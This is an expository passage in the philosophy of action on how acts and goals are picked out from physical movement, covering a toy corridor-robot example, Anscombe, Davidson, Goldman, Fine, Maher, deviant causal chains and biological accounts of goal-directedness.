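# How acts are picked out of physical movement, and what this means for attributing goals to a system from its behaviour

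## What is the difference between a physical trajectory and an act?

An act is something an agent does, as opposed to something that happens to it. Waving to a friend and crossing a road are acts, but shivering usually is not. A purely physical description of the same events contains only positions, speeds and forces. Philosophers of action ask what makes some movements acts, psychologists study how people divide the movement they watch into separate acts, and researchers who build formal models of agents ask when behaviour justifies attributing a goal. All of them need a way to get from a record of movement to a statement of what someone or something did.

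In an invented example, a robot moves along a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. At nine successive moments it occupies cells 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2. Cell 5 has a charging socket, and a floor plate in cell 4 toggles a lamp each time the robot rolls onto it. The lamp is off at the start.

Perhaps the robot charged itself, since it went to the socket, stayed for three moments and came back. It also crossed the plate twice, at moments 3 and 7, so someone interested in the lamp could report that the robot lit the corridor for a while and then turned the light off. A security guard might call the whole trajectory a patrol. The robot skipped cells 0, 1 and 6, which is slight evidence against a patrol, unless the nine moments are part of a longer round.

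| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Charging | goes | goes | goes | charges | charges | charges | returns | returns | returns |
| Working the lamp | nears plate | nears plate | lamp on | waits | waits | waits | lamp off | leaves | leaves |
| Patrolling | out | out | out | out | pauses | pauses | back | back | back |

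More physical detail would be of limited help. If the log also recorded the battery's voltage and the state of the lamp, an observer would know that the battery gained charge and that the lamp went on and off. But the plate lies between cell 2 and the socket, so any trip to the socket works the lamp. The observer couldn't tell whether the robot made the trip to work the lamp or worked it only because the plate was on the way to the socket. The observer couldn't even rule out that somebody pushed the robot the whole way, in which case the robot did nothing.

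The list of cells is a *trajectory*, the sequence of physical states a system passes through, described without purposes. Charging, working the lamp and patrolling would be *acts*. An *act description* is a phrase such as "charged itself" or "turned on the lamp". Many act descriptions can fit one movement, and philosophers disagree over whether it is then one act or several. A *goal* is an outcome that behaviour aims at, though accounts differ on what aiming requires. An *episode* is a stretch of a trajectory that someone treats as the pursuit of one goal. *Segmentation* means placing boundaries that divide a trajectory into acts or episodes. In the table, the charging row has boundaries after moments 3 and 6, the patrol row after 4 and 6, and the lamp row after 2, 3, 6 and 7.

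Porter (2011), in *Living in Spin*, a philosophical study of action and narrative, draws the line between trajectory and act with an equation from school physics. A body thrown with horizontal speed *u* and upward speed *v* follows the path

x = ut,  y = vt − ½gt²

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. It returns to its starting height at a distance of 2uv/g. The equations fix where the body is at every instant, and they contain no act. Porter then adds that the body is a baseball and that the point at distance 2uv/g is in the middle of one of your windows. The physics stays as it was, but now anyone would ask how the ball came to be on its way there. Porter also concedes that his equations are not quite free of human meaning, since he chose the coordinates for convenience. The corridor example has the same impurity in a stronger form. "Charging socket" describes a thing by its use;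 a strict physical record would have metal contacts at a certain voltage.

### Wittgenstein's question

Philosophers usually start from a simpler case than the corridor. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if one takes "my arm goes up" away from "I raise my arm". Ferrero (2008) points out in *Action* that a spasm might lift an arm in a way that no onlooker could distinguish from a deliberate raising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* adds the case of a sleeper whose arm rises because someone tickles him.

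On the common reading, Wittgenstein was asking for an extra ingredient that raising an arm has and an arm spasm lacks. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume looked for it in desires, volitions or acts of will that cause the movement. A modern version appeals to intentions. In *Wittgenstein's Subtraction Question*, Audi describes the plausible answers since the 1950s as broadly causal, but finds "caused by an intention" too simple as an answer.

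Wittgenstein was suspicious of the idea that a feeling of moving is what raising an arm adds to the arm's going up. He imagines a laboratory subject under an electric current who says, with his eyes shut, that he is moving his arm up and down while the arm stays still. The subject seems to have the feeling without the movement, so the feeling might be what an ordinary raising adds. Against this, Wittgenstein asks the reader to move an arm with eyes shut and try to believe that it is at rest and that only the muscles feel odd. He also remarks that people do not wait for their arms to go up, as they might wait for a pounding heart to settle. Some later philosophers reject the idea of subtracting the movement from the act. They think it presupposes that an act is a sum of simpler parts, and they expect every attempt to list the parts to fail.

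The spasm example shows only that the visible path of the arm is not enough to distinguish an act from a mere movement. A complete physical record would also cover the nerves and the brain, where a deliberate raising and a spasm presumably differ, just as a complete record of the robot would cover its memory and program. If the difference is a state of the brain, the record contains it, and the difficulty is to say which part of the record it is.

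Wittgenstein's example also already includes a person, a movement with an obvious beginning and end, and a description of that movement, so the only question left is whether the description applies. In the corridor, we have to work out all three before we can ask that question.

### Four tasks

To turn the corridor log into a report of acts, we have to find the agent, divide its movement into parts, describe each part and name the goal. Discussions of the subject often don't distinguish these four tasks.

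The log already records the robot as the thing that moves, but a record of every particle in the corridor would not. To find an agent in that record, someone has to decide which matter belongs to it, which could be the robot alone or the robot together with an operator who steers it by radio. Physics does not determine this choice. Porter observes that physicists may divide the world into systems in whatever way makes the calculation easiest, because the laws and the trajectories stay the same under every division.

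How to divide the movement is a separate question. The log's nine moments have eight gaps between them, and each gap may or may not hold a boundary, so even this short log can be cut into consecutive stretches in 2⁸ = 256 ways. Agreeing on the cuts doesn't settle how to describe each stretch, because several descriptions can be true of it at once. During moments 4 to 6, for example, the robot stood in cell 5, charged its battery (if current flowed), kept other robots off the socket and waited before turning off the lamp.

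A correct description of an act also does not establish its goal. Even if everyone agrees that the robot charged itself, it may have done so to have power for an errand that afternoon, or because a timetable required it, regardless of the battery's level. Conversely, an observer who learns from the robot's owner what it was there for may still be unsure which of its movements served that purpose.

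The separation matters because a method can succeed at one task when its user has already done the others without saying so. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) set out to define when a system can be consistently interpreted as if it were pursuing a goal. They start with a system that has finite sets of possible inputs and outputs and runs in discrete time steps. They also call the outputs actions. This suits their purpose, but results about goals that start there give no evidence that anyone could pick out the agent, or the units of its behaviour, from a purely physical description.

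### One trajectory or a whole policy

McGregor and colleagues also assume that the observer knows, or at least has a model of, the system's *policy*, a rule giving what the system would do, or with what probability, after every possible history of inputs, however long. A policy is traditionally written as a probability distribution over sequences of outputs a₁, a₂, … given sequences of inputs s₁, s₂, …, with the condition that the output at time *t* cannot depend on inputs that arrive after time *t* − 1. McGregor and colleagues prefer to build it one step at a time, from objects they call transducers. A transducer gives the probabilities of the next output. Once that output has occurred and an input has come in, it turns into another transducer, which does the same for the step after.

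A trajectory is far less than this. The corridor robot might be running any of three programs. Program A drives to the socket if the battery is low, stays there for three moments and returns; otherwise it stays in cell 2. Program B always makes the same trip. Program C makes it only if the lamp is off. When the battery is low and the lamp is off, all three produce the trajectory 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2.

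Two more runs would distinguish them. With a full battery and the lamp off, A stays while B and C set out. With a low battery and the lamp already on, C stays while A and B set out. The original log contains neither run, and recording the robot's positions more precisely that day would not have supplied them.

An observer usually has only one trajectory, or a handful, from whatever circumstances happened to arise. A policy covers far more than that, even for a toy robot. If the robot reads a battery gauge with ten possible values before each of its eight moves, there are 10⁸ possible sequences of readings, and the log covers only one. If the program also involves chance, the same readings could produce a different path the next day. An engineer who owns the robot can get much closer to the policy by reading the program, or by resetting the robot and running it again under new conditions.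 Somebody watching a wild animal or a stranger across the street cannot do either, and has to assume that the animal or person would behave in unseen situations much as they, or others like them, behaved in seen ones.

Even a complete policy does not give an account of acts, because it only links inputs to outputs. An observer can use it to tell program A from program B, but McGregor and colleagues find that in general many different combinations of beliefs and goals fit the same policy. Saying how many goals fit the corridor log, and how well, requires numbers.

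### Narrative editing

Anyone who reports that the robot charged itself has decided where the account starts and ends, which effects matter and what to leave out. These choices, called *narrative editing* here, turn a trajectory into an account of acts. The idea comes from Porter, who argues that every story reflects decisions about what to include, and that people need some rough version of the story before they can pick out an act.

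Small changes in what an account includes change the act it describes. If the account stops at moment 6, the robot went to the socket and charged, but if it continues to moment 9, the robot made a round trip. If it begins a minute earlier, with a technician setting the robot down in cell 2 to check its wheels, the whole run was a test. The robot also warmed the air and wore down the floor a little, but accounts of the run leave these effects out. Wittgenstein compares human behaviour to a point of light moving on a screen. One observer might study the point's path, another its changes of speed, and a third only how many loops it makes in a given time.

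Porter's own illustration is a series of physical events labelled

a₁, b₂, x₃, a₄, x₅, x₆, c₇, a₈, x₉, c₁₀, b₁₁

in which the *a* events belong to one act, the *b* events to another and the *c* events to a third, while the *x* events are background. A cook with several dishes on the go produces series of this kind. Without the labels there is only x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, one event after another. Cutting such a series into consecutive stretches would not recover the acts, because their parts are mixed together; someone has to sort the events as well. And even the unlabelled series is the product of editing, Porter adds, since somebody limited it to the movements of one person.

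The central question is whether a rule fixed in advance could take in the physical record and return the agent, the boundaries, the descriptions and the goals, without anyone making a choice for the case at hand. It is easy to write rules that do part of this. "Cut wherever the robot stops or starts" puts boundaries after moments 4 and 6 and reproduces the patrol row of the table. "Cut wherever the lamp changes" puts them after moments 2 and 6. Both rules are mechanical, but they disagree, so somebody has to choose between them. Choosing one rule for all logs seems quite different from choosing afresh for every story, but it helps only if that rule keeps giving acceptable answers when the cases change.

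Porter doubts that any formula can pick out even a simple kind of act from material trajectories alone. He challenges readers to devise one, and invites other readers to invent surroundings in which it gives the wrong answer. This test is unfair if the formula can use only the movement, since its opponents can change everything around it. It would be fairer to let the formula use the surroundings too. Porter would reply that the surroundings, before anyone selects from them, are the trajectories of every particle in the universe, and that someone must still say which ones are relevant to the act.

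Formal work on agency offers some partial answers. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) assumes that the physical dynamics of a system are known, which is a strong assumption, and pairs the system with a POMDP, a mathematical description of a decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot see the whole situation. One can then check, in principle, whether the system's internal states work as beliefs about the hidden part and whether its outputs are the best choices given those beliefs. *Agents and Devices* (2018) compares the simplicity of explanations instead. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" leaves the shape of its path unexplained. A thermostat is harder to classify, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Neither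 method depends on anyone's interpretation once the comparison has begun, but someone has already singled out the stone, the thermostat or the physical system as the thing to test.

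## Is one movement one act or several?

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s over whether the act descriptions that fit one movement all describe the same act or each describe a different one. Anyone who hopes to find acts in a physical record needs to know whether to look for one act with many descriptions or many acts in the same place.

### The pump and the light switch

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) imagines a man moving the handle of a pump up and down, which fills the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. The leaders of a murderous regime live in the house with their families, and someone has put a slow poison in the water source. The poisoner has told the man at the pump about the poison and about his hope that better people will take power once the leaders are dead. So in moving his arm the man is operating the pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the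 household.

Many other descriptions of the man are also true. In Anscombe's original passage, reprinted in *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching text from God and the Good Life, his muscles contract and his nerves produce certain substances. His arm casts a shadow on a rockery, and from one spot the shadow looks like a face. The pump clicks out a rhythm. Anscombe asks which of these descriptions tells us what the man is doing.

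Anscombe's test is to ask "Why?" in the sense that requests a reason for acting. The man can give such a reason for pumping, but not for beating out a rhythm if he replies that he didn't know he was doing it. The test excludes the descriptions that mention the rhythm and the shadow, and leaves four in a definite order. He moves his arm to operate the pump, operates the pump to replenish the supply, and replenishes the supply to poison the household. Each description after the first gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes. She concludes that there is one action with four descriptions. Moving his arm counts as pumping because his hand is on the handle of a working pump, and pumping counts as poisoning because the water is poisoned, so he does nothing extra at either step.

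In a 1963 paper reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) describes a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler to the fact that he is home. Davidson counts this as one act under four descriptions. He admits that we might hesitate to call the alerting an action, but he denies that this makes it something separate, such as a consequence of the flipping. The prowler's alarm is a consequence of the flipping, but the man's alerting the prowler is the flipping itself, described in terms of that consequence.

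### Intentional under one description and not another

The man's wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted a prowler. If the flipping and the alerting are the same event, as this view holds, it is hard to see how a reason could explain one and not the other.

Davidson answers that a reason explains an act only under a description. The reason consists of a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind and a belief that this act, described in a certain way, is of that kind. The man favoured acts that would turn on the light and believed that flipping the switch was one. He had no beliefs about prowlers. (Davidson's further claim that the reason also causes the act belongs to the question of what makes a movement an act at all.)

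"Intentionally" works the same way. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who strikes a man intentionally and strikes his father unintentionally, though he strikes only once. In Anscombe's example, a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is oak or that it belongs to Smith, yet sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same act.

Davidson argues that there is no class of intentional acts. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but does not intentionally kill Polonius, although Polonius is that man. If there were a class of intentional acts, this one killing would be both in it and outside it. Davidson does think there is a class of acts. In his view, a person is the agent of an event if what he did was intentional under some description. If someone pours away a cup of coffee, thinking it is tea, spilling the coffee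 is his act because he meant to empty the cup. If another person jogs his hand and the coffee spills, the spill isn't his act because it isn't something he did intentionally under any description.

Anscombe and Davidson disagree about what an agent has to know to act intentionally. For Anscombe, if the agent sincerely says "I was not aware I was doing that", the act was not intentional under that description. Davidson imagines a man who is making ten carbon copies as he writes. The man may be making them intentionally without knowing that he is succeeding, since he knows only that he is trying.

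### Basic acts and the accordion effect

The word "by" links the descriptions in these examples. The man lit the room by turning on the light, turned on the light by flipping the switch, and flipped the switch by moving his finger. The chain has to start somewhere, or he would need to do infinitely many things before he could do anything. In the 1960s Arthur Danto called the acts that start such chains *basic acts*. An agent does not perform a basic act by doing something else. Raising an arm is the usual example.

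Davidson calls basic acts "primitive actions" and argues that they are all bodily movements, in a broad sense that includes standing still and making a decision. One objection is that a person points a finger by contracting muscles, and perhaps contracts the muscles by making something happen in the brain, so pointing is not basic. Davidson accepts the physiology but says that whatever a person does to make the finger move is the pointing itself, not an earlier act that causes it. If he is also right that each such chain contains only one act, then every act is a basic act under some description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his conclusion that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature".

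Joel Feinberg noticed in 1965 that we can stretch or squeeze the account of an act like an accordion. When a man moves his finger to flip a switch, and so lights the room and alerts a prowler, we can say only that he moved his finger, or we can also say that he flipped the switch, lit the room and alerted the prowler. Each effect of the movement can supply a new description of what he did, even if he did not foresee it. But a man who frightens his guest into opening a window has not himself opened it, although his behaviour caused it to open, so tracing causes is not enough to tell us how far the account can stretch. Within its limits, whoever describes the act chooses where the account ends.

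### Many acts, or acts with parts

Alvin Goldman rejected the single act in 1970. On his view, as Maher, in *Action individuation*, summarises it, an act is the exemplification of a property by an agent at a time. One can write it as a triple:

⟨agent, property, time⟩

Two descriptions pick out the same act only if the agent, the property and the time all match. Moving a finger and alerting a prowler are different properties, since a person can have either without the other. The man at the switch therefore performed at least five acts, counting the movement of his finger.

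One argument that flipping the switch and lighting the room are separate acts uses the word "by". The man lit the room by flipping the switch, but he did not flip the switch by lighting the room. If the two were the same act, anything true of one would be true of the other, and he would have lit the room by lighting the room. A defender of the single act can reply that "by", like "intentionally", is sensitive to how we describe the act, so swapping one description for another can make a true sentence false.

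Maher reports another argument, about causes. The movement of the man's hand caused the room to light up. If that movement was his alerting of the prowler, then his alerting of the prowler caused the room to light up, which sounds backwards. Defenders of Davidson's view have to say that this is true but misleading, because it identifies the movement by a later effect. We accept similar sentences, such as "The first president of the United States was born in 1732", although nobody was president that year. The comparison shows that the reply is coherent, but the sentence about the prowler still sounds worse.

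Goldman's critics complain that he finds far too many acts. If the man moved his hand swiftly, then moving it and moving it swiftly are two properties and so two acts, and every further detail adds another. Goldman can reply that the additional acts take no additional effort. He arranges them as a tree that grows out of a basic act, and a person who performs the basic act in the right circumstances thereby performs the others. This makes the large number easier to accept, but it also brings him closer to his opponents, because his whole tree corresponds to their single act and its branches to their descriptions of that act.

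Judith Jarvis Thomson and Irving Thalberg developed a position between these two in the 1970s, on which an act can have other events as parts. Turning on the light includes the movement of the finger, the closing of the switch and the bulb's lighting up. Alerting the prowler includes the prowler's alarm as well. On most versions, moving a hand and moving it swiftly are the same act, because the speed is not a further event. This position probably comes closest to how people ordinarily count acts. Maher objects that it needs a principle for deciding which descriptions add a part. He credits Carl Ginet with the best defence of the position, but thinks Ginet's criteria look as if they were made to fit the problems of the other two positions.

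### The time of a killing

A man shoots another on Monday, and the victim dies of the wound on Friday. The shooting was over on Monday. On Wednesday the victim was still alive, so the killing seems not to have happened yet. One event cannot be both over and yet to come, so the shooting and the killing would have to be two acts.

Davidson believed that he was the first to put this puzzle in print, in a 1969 paper about a poisoning, though Anscombe had already asked when the man at the pump poisons the household. Those who believe in a single act have to say that the killing took place on Monday. On their view, a killing is an action that caused a death. Nobody could truly say on Wednesday that the gunman had killed his victim, because the victim had not yet died. The description became true only with the death, but the event it describes had already happened on Monday. Davidson replaced his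 first solution in 1985, though he still preferred it to what he called the radical alternatives.

Goldman's criterion makes the shooting and the killing two acts whatever their dates, because they exemplify different properties. Goldman identifies an act by its agent, property and time, but his criterion does not determine the time of the killing. Suppose the gunman shoots on Monday and the victim dies on Friday. If the killing happens on Friday, the gunman may be asleep or dead when he performs it. If it happens on Monday, it is over by Wednesday, while the victim is still alive.

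If the killing has parts, it begins with the shot and ends with the death, so it is still under way on Wednesday. This view avoids saying that the victim outlived his own killing. But if the gunman dies on Tuesday, it implies that he goes on killing the victim for three days after his own death. A defender could reply that a farmer who puts down slow rat poison may well be killing rats while he sleeps. We seem to accept that an act continues while its effects are still unfolding, at least when the agent is alive.

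Fine (2022), in *Acts and Embodiment*, thinks much of the puzzle comes from loose wording. It may be unclear when Smith killed Jones, but an *act* can occur only while someone is performing it, and Smith performs nothing after he pulls the trigger. The act of killing therefore took place on Monday. But Fine thinks the killing and the shooting were different acts, so he has to explain how two acts can happen at exactly the same time.

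### Fine's layered acts

His explanation starts from objects in general. Fine holds that an object and a property can combine to form a new object. If *b* is the original object, the *basis*, and φ is the property, the *gloss*, he writes the result as b/φ, which one can read as "b under the description φ". Socrates under the description "philosopher" is one of his examples. Three rules do most of the work:

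- b/φ exists if and only if b exists and has the property φ.
- Two such objects are the same if and only if their bases are the same and their glosses are the same.
- b/φ has the same ordinary properties as b, including its time and place.

Acts are layered in this way. Fine now takes the core of Smith's killing of Jones to be an act of trying or willing, though in 1982 he took it to be a bodily movement. Adding the glosses of pulling a trigger, shooting and killing, in that order, gives ((c/φ₁)/φ₂)/φ₃. By the third rule, each layer happens when the one below it does, so the killing happened on Monday, when the trying did.

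Jones's death is still part of the killing, because it is part of the gloss "caused the death of Jones". Fine distinguishes this from the way turning one's head is part of the combined act of turning one's head and scratching one's nose. An act has to last as long as its components, but it need not last as long as whatever its gloss mentions. He suggests that people who date the killing to Friday have confused these two ways of being a part. The account also gives "by" a simple meaning in such cases. "Smith killed Jones by shooting him" is true because the act of shooting is the layer beneath the act of killing.

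Fine also argues against the idea that acts are intentional only under a description. "The police are looking for the mayor" can mean that they want the mayor as such, or that they are hunting a murderer who, unknown to them, is the mayor. If "intentional" were sensitive to descriptions in the same way, "Smith's act of killing was intentional" should also have two meanings, but Fine can hear only one. He concludes that the word "killing" specifies what the act is, and isn't just one way of referring to it. This argument relies heavily on intuitions about English, and someone who believes in a single act could reply that "intentional" is an unusual word.

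Fine's acts are almost as hard to find in a physical record as Davidson's descriptions. He is inclined to count any modification of the core as a further act, which leaves an observer with an enormous number of candidates. He also thinks the mind supplies a template for acts and the world determines what fills it, but admits that it is not altogether clear how much each contributes.

### Acts and what they license

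Maher objects that all three older answers compare acts by their times, places, causes and effects. He proposes to compare them by what licenses them and what they license. In his main example, a baseball player, Martin, hits a pitch. He could do so only because it was his turn to bat. Once he has hit it, he may and should run to first base, and the fielders should try to get him out. Maher claims that this change in what everyone may and should do makes the hit the act it is. A fan who ran onto the field and swung at the same pitch could not have made a hit, even if he sent the ball to the same spot.

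The batter's swing and the fan's swing could be physically alike in every detail, so no one could distinguish them using a record of bat and ball. A record of the whole stadium and the whole game might contain the difference, but only a reader who knew the rules of baseball could find it. Maher takes no position on whether such rules ultimately reduce to physical facts.

Maher extends the idea to acts outside games. When Elizabeth, alone on her sofa, lifts her arm, she uses the authority that people normally have over their own bodies, and anyone who saw her would be entitled to ask why she did it. Or suppose a chess player irritates his coach by moving his rook to a square the coach would have advised against. Davidson would count one act here, but Maher counts two, because moving the rook changes the state of the game and irritating the coach changes the relationship between player and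 coach.

Maher explains what would make two acts different, but his proposal often gives no way to tell whether a given pair differs. For instance, he leaves open whether Martin's hitting the pitch is the same act as his hitting the ball. He also defines an act as an event for which an agent is responsible, where an agent is someone who can properly be questioned, praised or blamed. By this definition, the charging robot of the previous section probably performs no acts, though its owner may.

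### What the dispute settles for an observer

This dispute gives an observer with a complete film of the man at the pump little help in deciding what to report. Nearly everyone agrees that he moved his arm, pumped, replenished the supply and poisoned the household. They disagree about whether these are one act, four acts or several overlapping ones, and more footage would not help them decide. Maher quotes Ginet's verdict that the question is "not much more than a verbal dispute". Fine disagrees, and believes that those who count one act are wrong both about what exists and about how the language works. Hornsby's vocabulary lets an observer avoid the issue by distinguishing actions from the things people do. When a woman flips a switch and turns on a light, she performs one action, but there are two things that she did.

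Ginet's verdict seems right about counting acts but too hasty about their boundaries. Someone who divides a record into acts must decide whether the stretch labelled "killing" stops on Monday or on Friday, and the answer depends on which theory is true, or at least on which one the observer adopts. This choice made no difference in the corridor, where the lamp responded at once, but with a slow poison it could move a boundary by weeks.

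The number of acts does not determine the goal either. Even if the man at the pump performs a single act, an observer still has to choose which description of it gives his goal. One method is to ask Anscombe's series of "Why?" questions and take the last answer. But the answers need not end with the poisoning, since he may be poisoning the household to bring better people to power. A correct answer may also be incomplete. In Davidson's example, James's intention in going to church is to please his mother, but he may want to please her because he enjoys it or only because he thinks it his duty.

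The answers may also stop sooner, as with Anscombe's man who knows that the water is poisoned but says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. The arm movements, the water and the deaths are the same as in the first man's case, and he knows as much as the first man did, yet he does not poison the household intentionally. An observer might be able to tell the two men apart in a different situation, as with the corridor robot's three programs. If the cistern were already full of clean water, the man doing his job would stop, while the other would look for another way to get the poison into the house. Otherwise, the observer would have to ask the man what he was doing it for, and Anscombe questions whether people can determine what they intend just by saying so.

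## What makes a movement an act?

In Anscombe's example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. If a spasm had moved his arm in the same way, the water would still have reached the house, but nobody would say that he had pumped it there. Philosophers have variously located the difference in the movement's causes, the agent's control over it, the results that the behaviour reliably reaches, and the history behind it. Which of these is right determines what an observer needs to know, besides the movement's trajectory, to identify an act.

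### Reasons as causes

In a 1963 paper, Davidson argued that the reason for which someone acts is also a cause of the act. Suppose the man at the light switch wants light and also wants to know whether a new bulb works. Either wish would give him a reason to flip the switch, but he may have acted on only one. According to Davidson, the wish he acted on is the one that caused him to flip the switch. On the causal theory, a movement is an act if a suitable desire and belief, or an intention, caused it.

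An observer would therefore have to find the wish for light in a record of the man's brain. Even that would not be enough, as Davidson himself showed ten years later with the example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slacken and the other man falls. His desire and belief cause the movement that they give him a reason to make, but he never chooses to let go.

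Philosophers call such a route from reason to movement a deviant causal chain. Kaya (2021), in *Narrative Explanations of Action*, distinguishes chains that deviate before any act begins, like the climber's, from chains that deviate afterwards. If a man shoots at an enemy and misses, but frightens a herd of wild boar that tramples the enemy to death, he has still performed the act of firing a gun, and the only doubt is whether he killed the enemy intentionally. The climber's case is a bigger problem for the theory because it seems to contain all the causes the theory requires, but no act.

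Causal theorists have tried to exclude these chains by adding conditions. Kaya tests them on the case of a philosopher who plans to distract a tiresome companion by knocking over a glass of water. The plan makes him so nervous that his hand shakes and knocks the glass over. One proposal is that the intention must cause the movement immediately, with no nervousness in between. But no intention moves a hand immediately, since signals must first travel from the brain to the muscles. Alfred Mele responds that the act already begins in the brain. In that case, the intention could cause the nervousness just as immediately, since that also begins in the brain, and the accident would meet the condition.

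A second proposal rules out any chain in which nervousness is a necessary link. This looks ad hoc, and it also excludes too much. George Wilson imagines a weightlifter who feels slightly nervous just before a lift and could not have raised the weight without that nervousness. It would be absurd to deny that lifting the weight is something he does.

Mele's more promising suggestion is that the intention must also direct the movement and sustain it to the end. The climber's intention, if he has one, does not steer his hands as they open. Scott Sehon objects that a typist may begin by directing her fingers and then carry on automatically. Kaya doubts that automatic typing is an act in a demanding sense, though it seems odd to say that someone who has copied out a whole letter stopped acting after the first paragraph. Sehon's more serious objection is that directing a movement means steering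 it towards something, and the causal theory was supposed to explain aiming at a goal without assuming it.

As with Wittgenstein's spasm, a complete record of the body would presumably contain the difference. An observer might even learn to recognise it from examples, but somebody would have to say which examples were acts. Nobody has managed to state the rule behind those judgements, and Davidson despaired of doing so.

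The corridor robot could have a similar fault. A low-battery signal might start its charging routine, which might overload the motor controller and make the robot lurch to the socket by accident. The list of cells could be the same as on a normal run. An engineer could find the fault by opening the robot, but only because she knows how it is supposed to work.

### Control during the movement

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the agent is guiding it while it happens, and that causal theorists are wrong to look at earlier events instead. His example is a spider walking across a table. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the spider directly controls its legs, and their movements serve to take it from one place to another. This modest kind of action requires no plans or reasons. If a boy tied strings to the legs and pulled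 them, the legs could follow the same paths, but the spider would not be walking.

An agent can guide a movement without constantly correcting it. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill and who leaves the controls alone because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. He is still guiding the car if he is ready to intervene. If the driver were asleep, the car might follow the same path. An observer could not distinguish the two drivers by the trajectory alone and would have to know their policies, that is, what each would have done if the car had drifted.

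The observer would also need to know who or what is guiding the movement. Pupils widen as the light fades, and some mechanism controls how far, but the person does not guide them. Someone with a paralysed left arm can push it along a path with her right. Her intention guides both arms, but she directly controls only the right arm's movement. Mele suggests that control is direct when the intention governs a movement without first producing another act that governs it. But people move their arms by contracting their muscles, and on Davidson's view contracting them can itself be an act, so ordinary arm movements might fail this test. Hornsby avoids the problem by distinguishing a person's moving her arm, which is the act and starts inside the body, from the arm's movement. This keeps the control direct, but a film of the arm would not show the beginning of the act.

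Where the agent ends is easy enough to say for the spider. But a corridor robot steered by radio guides very little by itself, while the robot and its operator together guide the whole trip. Frankfurt's test therefore works only once someone has decided whether to test the robot alone or the robot with its operator.

### The same end by different routes

Some writers hoped to identify goals without looking inside the system at all. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow explained purpose through negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the behaviour that is heading for it. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite emphasised in 1953 that a goal-directed system would reach its goal in a wide range of circumstances. Ernest Nagel combined the two ideas in 1977. As Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*,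 explains, Nagel looked for two properties:

- *Plasticity*: the system can reach the goal along different paths and from different starting points.
- *Persistence*: when something disturbs the system, changes inside it compensate and keep it on course.

Nagel's example is the human body, which keeps the blood at about 90 per cent water however much a person drinks or sweats.

This approach suits an observer because it requires only more trajectories. The observer could start the corridor robot in cell 0 and then in cell 6, or block its way for a while. If it reached the socket every time, charging would look like its goal. From cell 6 it would reach the socket without crossing the lamp's floor plate, so if it then stayed at the socket, the lamp would look like a side effect.

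But a marble in a bowl has both properties too. It comes to rest at the bottom wherever someone releases it, and it rolls back after a push. Nagel therefore added a third condition, "orthogonality", which he took from Gerd Sommerhoff. Roughly, the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently of each other. Near the bottom of the bowl, the force that pushes the marble back is

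F = −kx

where *x* is the marble's distance from the lowest point and *k* is a constant that depends on its weight and the shape of the bowl. Once *x* has a value, so does *F*. How much a person drinks does not determine how much water the kidneys release in the same way, since the kidneys may be diseased. Okasha finds the condition somewhat obscure. One difficulty is that a complete physics of a *healthy* kidney might tie output to intake just as firmly as the bowl ties *F* to *x*. Whether the two can vary independently then depends on which facts about the kidney the observer holds fixed.

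A further objection is that behaviour can be directed at a goal that no longer exists. A salmon may swim back towards the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up. The fish never arrives, and no signal from the stream can correct its course. The salmon still seems to have been heading for its stream, so neither arrival nor feedback from the goal can be necessary for behaviour to be goal-directed.

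Someone who defines goals by behaviour can reply that the salmon would have reached the stream if it had still been flowing. This helps, but the salmon might also have swum up a different stream with the same smell, so they have to explain why one hypothetical case reveals the goal and the other does not. Okasha prefers to define goals by something inside the system rather than by behaviour, ideally a state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. This answers the objection because a salmon's memory of a smell can exist even if the stream does not. But an observer now has to look inside the salmon and recognise a representation.

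The biologist Ernst Mayr had also explained goal-directedness by something inside the system, an evolved program that guides the process to its end. Nagel objected that nobody can see the program, so people must judge by something else when they call a process goal-directed. Okasha replies that Nagel has confused how we tell that something has a goal with what having a goal is. If Okasha is right, plasticity and persistence can still be good evidence of a goal, though they are weaker evidence about people, who often drop a goal at the first setback or take up another. Okasha does not accept Mayr's program either, because genes respond too much to their surroundings to work as a fixed set of instructions.

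### Millikan's argument from selection

Even an observer's initial record may depend on assumptions about purpose. In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that nobody can pick out an animal's behaviour without at least implicitly guessing at its biological function. She imagines a mouse, Amos, running away from the cat on her kitchen floor. He is also running towards a broom, towards London and away from magnetic north, thirteen times as fast as the second hand of the clock. There are endless true descriptions of his movement, and a science of behaviour can use only a few of them.

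In another of her examples, a rat's movement pushes a bar down. The movement also casts a long shadow across the floor, brings a food pellet into the cage and makes the watching experimenter smile. The rattle of the falling pellet makes the rat next door salivate. Surely a rat psychologist does not have to explain all of these effects.

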